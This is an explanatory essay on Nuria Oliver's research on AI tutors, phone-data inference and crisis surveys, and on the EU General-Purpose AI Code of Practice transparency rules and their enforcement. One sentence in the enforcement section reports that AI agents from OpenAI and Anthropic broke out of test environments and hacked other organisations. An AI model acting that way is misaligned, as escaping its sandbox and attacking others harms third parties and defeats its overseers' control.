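Oliver's warning that people will lose skills they hand over to AI has had little direct testing. Her group has started to compare different kinds of AI tutor. Lucile Favero, a doctoral student at ELLIS Alicante, is developing its Socratic tutor, MAIKE, which finds weaknesses in a student's argument and asks critical questions about them. In the experiment in *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026), students wrote an essay alone for about 30 minutes, then spent about an hour revising it with either MAIKE or a general educational chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned students within each class to one of the two systems and called both "the chatbot".

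This design can show whether structured questioning works better than ordinary tutoring, but not whether AI weakens students' writing, because both chatbots had instructions not to supply answers or essay text and no group worked without a chatbot. A two-hour session is also too short to measure lasting skills. ELLIS Alicante also plans to compare MAIKE with traditional teaching and measure how much students remember, which would be a better test of Oliver's warning.

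In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodríguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025) developed a way to grade chatbots' replies to people in six kinds of mental health crisis. Experts wrote the grading scale, and a language model applies it. Replies score well if they acknowledge the crisis, offer safe ways to cope, suggest professional help and ask about a crisis plan, and badly if they ignore the danger or make it worse. The method can grade far more conversations than clinicians could read, but it relies on one language model to judge another, and it doesn't measure whether the person recovers.

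### What a phone reveals about its user

Oliver's earlier research at Telefónica shows why she worries about manipulation. In 2014 Martin Pielot, Oliver and colleagues tracked 24 people's phones for two weeks. They predicted whether the owners would look at a new message within a few minutes, using simple signals such as screen activity and whether the ringer was on. The predictions were right about 71% of the time.

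In 2015 Pielot, Oliver and two colleagues used phone data to infer when people were bored. Over two weeks they collected more than 40 million records of phone use from 54 people, along with 4,398 reports of how bored the users felt. Their model relied on how recently someone had communicated, how intensely they were using the phone, the time of day, and their age and sex. It scored 82.9% on a measure called the area under the curve. Given one bored moment and one other moment, it would rank the bored one higher about 83% of the time, which is not the same as getting 83% of its guesses right.

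A second study, with 16 people, suggested that users were more likely to open recommended articles when the model classified them as bored. The researchers saw this as a way to offer people something interesting at a welcome time. A company that earns money from attention could use the same model to interrupt people when they are least likely to resist.

Protecting the content of messages isn't enough to protect privacy, since patterns of use can reveal a mood. The evidence on manipulation is more limited. The study is consistent with Oliver's claim that models of people can influence their decisions, but opening an article is a small decision, and 16 people is a very small sample. The researchers also didn't test whether the articles changed anyone's opinions or made them less bored.

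### Phone data for the public good

Oliver has argued for over a decade that the same kind of data can help governments. In a 2014 study, she and colleagues including Lepri and Pentland combined anonymous, aggregated phone data with demographic statistics to predict which areas of London would be crime hotspots. Their predictions were right almost 70% of the time. Aggregation protects individuals, but these predictions can still harm a neighbourhood. If police patrol an area more because the model flagged it, they will probably record more crime there, and the model will look more accurate than it is.

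Her proposed safeguards concern who gets access to the data and in what form. In 2018 she and a large group of researchers, led by Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye, described four ways for phone companies to share what they know:

- They can release a limited dataset to selected partners under contract.
- They can let researchers analyse the data remotely, on the company's own systems.
- They can answer approved questions without releasing any records, as in the OPAL project.
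- They can publish ready-made statistics or artificial data with similar patterns.

When researchers can explore the records more freely, they can discover more, but they could also reveal more about individuals. Statistics on daily travel between districts may be enough to model an epidemic, for example, but not to study how one household's movements change after a job loss. The proposals control privacy risks better than they control what the data is used for, so someone still has to decide whether a government should be asking a particular question at all.

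### The COVID-19 survey and the XPRIZE model

As the Valencian president's commissioner, Oliver had the chance to use phone data in a crisis. The data could show that people were moving less, but not whether they had symptoms or had lost their income. In late March 2020, two weeks into Spain's lockdown, her team launched an anonymous online survey of 24 questions about social contacts, work, finances and health. It drew more than 150,000 responses in its first week and over 700,000 in total.

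The survey was fast and cheap, but its size doesn't make it representative. People chose to take part, and those without internet access could not. If 5% of the population has symptoms and people with symptoms are twice as likely to respond, about 9.5% of responses will report symptoms, whether the survey collects 7,000 or 700,000. Researchers can adjust the results for age, sex and region, but they can't adjust for people's reasons for responding if they haven't measured them. Because the survey was anonymous, the team also couldn't follow individuals from one month to the next, so the 700,000 responses may include many from the same people.

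Oliver's Valencian team also won the XPRIZE Pandemic Response Challenge, an international competition that ended in March 2021. Its entry used a neural network to predict new infections in more than 200 countries and regions from recent case numbers and twelve types of government measure, such as closing schools. A second part used such predictions to propose up to ten plans for each place, ranging from strict measures with few expected infections to looser ones with more, so that a government could choose the balance it preferred.

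The organisers compared the predictions with real infections in the following weeks. They judged the plans largely through simulation, because nobody can observe what would have happened under a different policy. Governments tend to tighten restrictions when infections are already rising, so a model trained on their past choices may misestimate the effect of each measure.

The plans also depended on how burdensome each restriction was assumed to be. A model can calculate how many infections to expect if schools close, but people have to decide how much a month of lost schooling matters. Oliver's team was open about this trade-off and offered several plans instead of one. The competition scored infections and the burden of restrictions, neither of which directly measures wellbeing.

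## The transparency rules she helped to write for the EU Code of Practice

In September 2024 the European Commission appointed Oliver to help lead the drafting of the Code, citing her independence and her expertise in AI, according to a press release from ELLIS Alicante (2024). The appointment gave her the chance to turn transparency, one of her FATEN principles, into detailed rules for companies. Her title in the press release is chair of the "Transparency Working Group", but she was co-chair of Working Group 1, which covered both transparency and copyright.

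### Who wrote the Code

Oliver wrote the Transparency Chapter with Rishi Bommasani, the group's vice-chair for transparency and a Stanford researcher who measures how open AI companies are. Her co-chair, Alexander Peukert, and Céline Castets-Renard, both law professors, wrote the Copyright Chapter. Nine other experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led three groups on systemic risk and wrote the Safety and Security Chapter.

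The AI Office chose these 13 drafters and didn't pay them. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and collected comments on each. More than 1,400 people took part and sent over 1,600 written submissions, according to the European Commission's questions and answers on the Code. The final text appeared on 10 July 2025, over two months after the deadline in the AI Act.

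The drafters could adopt rules that most participants opposed. But the AI Office gave them legal advice throughout, and the Code would have had little effect if companies had refused to sign it or the Commission had found it inadequate. So although the Chapter bears Oliver's name, it may not be what she would have written alone. She and the other chairs signed a declaration that prohibits them from disclosing details of the drafting until 10 July 2030, unless the AI Office agrees in writing.

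### What signatories commit to do

Oliver and Bommasani, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter*, set out three measures:

- Document the model. By the time a signatory releases a model on the EU market, it must have recorded everything listed in the Model Documentation Form, though it may use a different format. It updates the record when the model changes, and keeps old versions until ten years after the release.
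- Provide the information. The signatory gives downstream providers their part of the documentation without waiting for a request. If they need more to understand the model's limits or to comply with the Act, it answers within 14 days, save in exceptional circumstances. The AI Office has to ask for its part, and sets the deadline.
- Protect the records. The signatory checks their quality, keeps them as evidence of compliance and guards against unintended changes.

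The form covers details ranging from the model's name and licence to its training data, computing and energy use. Ticked boxes beside each item show whether it is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. National authorities must request information through the AI Office, typically when they are checking a high-risk system that one company has built on another's model. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, and cover only what is strictly necessary. The recipients must keep the information confidential and secure.

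### What each reader would see

Suppose a company trains a language model with 7.0 × 10¹⁰ parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. It uses 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common estimate of the computation is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × (7.0 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴

The 6 stands for about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The result is well above the Commission's rough threshold of 10²³ for a general-purpose model but below 10²⁵, the level above which the Act presumes systemic risk.

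Suppose also that training took 75 days on 2,400 chips and used 4,300 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity. If the company reports each figure with the lowest precision that the form allows, the readers get the following:

| | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7.0 × 10¹⁰ | 50–100 billion | 50–100 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.5 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10¹³ | Nothing |
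| Operations in training | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | Nothing |
| Training time | 80 days; 200,000 chip-days | 1–3 months | Nothing |
| Electricity for training | 4,300 MWh | 4,300 MWh | Nothing |

A national authority can't tell from the figure of 10²⁴ alone whether the model is far below the threshold for systemic risk or just under it. The form also gives the authority, to two significant figures, the amount of computation the model needs for a set task, such as generating 100,000 tokens. A model that uses all its parameters for every token needs roughly two operations per parameter per token, so the company would report about 1.4 × 10¹⁶. An official could divide this by 200,000 to get 7.0 × 10¹⁰, the exact size that the form reserves for the AI Office. The rounding therefore protects trade secrets less than it seems to, which makes the duty of confidentiality more important.

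Downstream providers learn much less. A firm building recruitment software on this model would find out its intended uses, the broad sources of its training data and how the company cleaned that data. Only the authorities would automatically get the description of any measures against bias in the data. This gap is awkward because Oliver, who co-wrote the text, has studied differences in how models treat faces. The firm can request the description if it needs it to understand the model's limitations, but the company may withhold trade secrets.

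### How the rules changed between drafts

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) contained a fairly general table of what companies should document. A month later, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* made the table much more specific. In March 2025, Oliver and Bommasani replaced the table with the form in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

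| | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon emissions from training | Included | Absent | Absent |
| Owner, location and energy sources of the hardware | Included | Absent | Absent |
| Names of data-labelling firms, and number and location of their workers | Included | Absent | Absent |
| Share of data from each source | Included | Absent | Absent |
| Products that supplied user data | Included | Included | Absent |
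| Test results | All models | Only models with systemic risk | Not in the form |
| Deadline for extra requests from downstream providers | None | "In a timely manner" | 14 days |
| How long to keep old documentation | Not specified | 10 years after the model's withdrawal | 10 years after its release |
| Publication | Encouraged | Encouraged | Encouraged |

The December draft would also have given downstream providers the exact number of parameters, where the final form gives them a range.

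Some of the removed items went beyond the wording of the Act, which mentions energy consumption but not emissions or data workers. Without them, though, the remaining information is less useful. In the example, 4,300 MWh would cause about 215 tonnes of carbon dioxide on a grid that emits 50 grams per kilowatt-hour, and about 3,000 tonnes on one that emits 700. The AI Office would know the electricity use but not which figure was closer to the actual emissions. Oliver has repeatedly listed AI's carbon footprint among its main harms.

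The Act's wording does not explain as easily why test results were dropped from the form, because Article 53 explicitly includes a model's testing process and evaluation results. The Safety and Security Chapter covers further documentation for models with systemic risk. The provider of a model without systemic risk could complete the form without reporting any test results, and might then have to supply them separately.

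Other changes made the rules stricter or clearer. The 14-day limit is easier to enforce than "timely", and the recommended length for describing the training process doubled from 200 to 400 words. Publication was voluntary from the first draft, so it wasn't a late concession. The drafts don't show who asked for these changes or whether Oliver supported them.

### Objections to the Code

The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, commented on the Chapter three times during the drafting. It welcomed the result as an important step but objected that companies don't have to publish their documentation. Journalists, researchers and civil society groups therefore have no right to see it. The ODI also criticised the form's open text boxes, which a company could fill with generalities. It wanted more specific questions, machine-readable answers that regulators could compare, and the names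 of the organisations that label data.

The Commission maintains that the Code can't extend the obligations in the Act, and Article 53 requires this documentation only for authorities and downstream providers. A duty to publish it would probably need a change in the law. The drafters therefore have a good defence for not requiring publication, although the law can still be criticised for omitting it. This doesn't justify vague text boxes, because the drafters could have specified what a good answer contains without creating a new duty. At least some companies can publish the documentation, since Hugging Face, which hosts open models, soon published reports in the EU's format.

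The Chapter's documentation is for regulators and engineers, so the Chapter is narrower than Oliver's own idea of transparency, which includes non-experts. The public is entitled only to the summary of training content, and the AI Office wrote the template for that summary separately.

The ODI and other groups also complained that the final round of drafting focused on the companies. Throughout the process, model providers had their own workshops with the chairs, while most other participants met the chairs in large online meetings where few people could speak. The Act gives providers a bigger role than civil society, and they know best what they can document. But they had an interest in disclosing less, so the drafters needed equally detailed criticism from people who wanted more disclosure.

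Rightsholders objected mainly to the copyright rules, which were Peukert's part. In April 2025 Spain's culture minister, Ernest Urtasun, complained that the third draft reduced companies' obligations to "reasonable efforts", according to La Moncloa's *Urtasun urges the European Commission to revise the Artificial Intelligence Code* (2025). The final version strengthened the commitment to respect authors' machine-readable opt-outs from data mining. But it only encourages companies to publish a summary of their copyright policy, which earlier drafts had required them to make public. COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) calls this a missed opportunity.

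Companies had the opposite complaint. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta refused to sign, arguing that the requirements would stifle innovation, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to join. The Commission replies that the Code adds no burden to what the Act already requires. This is largely convincing for the Transparency Chapter, because Meta has to document its models even without signing. "Forcing" is also too strong, although the Commission does give companies reasons to sign.

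The form limits who sees what, and recipients must keep the information confidential. These protections address the worry about trade secrets, but they can't rule out a leak, and a form that required more detail would have made a leak more damaging. The ODI's wish for detail therefore conflicts with the companies' wish for secrecy, at least for information such as the exact mix of training data. The conflict is much smaller for bias measures or carbon emissions, which would be of little use to a competitor.

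### Who signed

The European Commission announced 26 signatories on 1 August 2025, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. In September 2026 the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the list.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security Chapter. Because it did not sign the transparency chapter, which Oliver helped to write, it must show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency rules.

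The signatories now have a task force, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. It first met in January 2026, according to *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

### Enforcement since August 2026

In the first year, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet met every commitment as acting in good faith. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models and order changes, and the Commission can fine companies up to 3% of their annual worldwide turnover. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the rules.

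The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler takes them as a sign that the office now expects companies to have drafted their documentation. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, so he has seen the process from their side. The AI Office has also opened a reporting channel for downstream providers, which could help a firm whose supplier ignores the 14-day limit.

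Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked leading developers how they prevent the theft of their models, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including developers that had not published their summary of training data. Neither article reports a request for a completed Model Documentation Form.

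The most serious cases so far concern safety. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that in December 2026 the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations. A record of a model's size and training data would not have prevented this, but it could help investigators work out which model was involved and how the company built it.

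The July 2025 text of the Code was still current in September 2026, and the AI Office must review it at least every two years. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), a set of amendments to the Act called the AI Omnibus has delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. National authorities would mostly use the Transparency Chapter's form to check high-risk systems, so they will have less reason to ask for it until those rules apply.

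### Whether developers have become more open

Two assessments have compared signatories with other companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies from 0 to 100 on what they disclose about their main models. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and how people use the models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the two averages aren't strictly comparable because the team changed its questions and added new companies. Some companies did become more secretive. For example, the Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed its training computation and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

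Signatories scored slightly higher than other companies, mostly because they published more about topics such as usage policies. The difference is weak evidence of the Code's effect. The team completed its scoring before October 2025, barely two months after the rules began to apply, and companies that were already more open may have been readier to sign. Signatories' scores varied widely. IBM scored 95, while Mistral was in the bottom group with xAI and Midjourney, whose average was 15. IBM's score suggests that a company can publish most of this information and stay in business, although IBM sells mainly to other companies, which may reward openness more than consumers do. Bommasani co-wrote the index, so it isn't a fully independent check on the rules he helped write.

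In *MÖVE*, a later study for Germany's public sector, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) checked public documents for 39 models against 21 questions based on the Transparency Chapter and its form. They work for the Bundesdruckerei, the German federal printing company, and had no part in writing the Code. They found that signatories were only slightly more open than non-signatories. Hardly any developer gave good information on computation, energy, training data or measures against bias.

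One researcher did most of the scoring and a second checked a sample, according to a companion paper, *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (2026). One of the criteria was whether the developer had signed the Code. If the comparison counted it, signatories had a small built-in advantage, which would make their narrow lead even less impressive.

Both assessments measure what companies tell the public, which the Code encourages but does not require. A signatory could complete every item on the form, keep it ready for the AI Office and still do badly on either assessment. Low scores therefore show that voluntary publication has achieved little so far, but not that companies are breaking the rules. Only the companies and the regulators who request the forms can judge whether the confidential documentation is any better.
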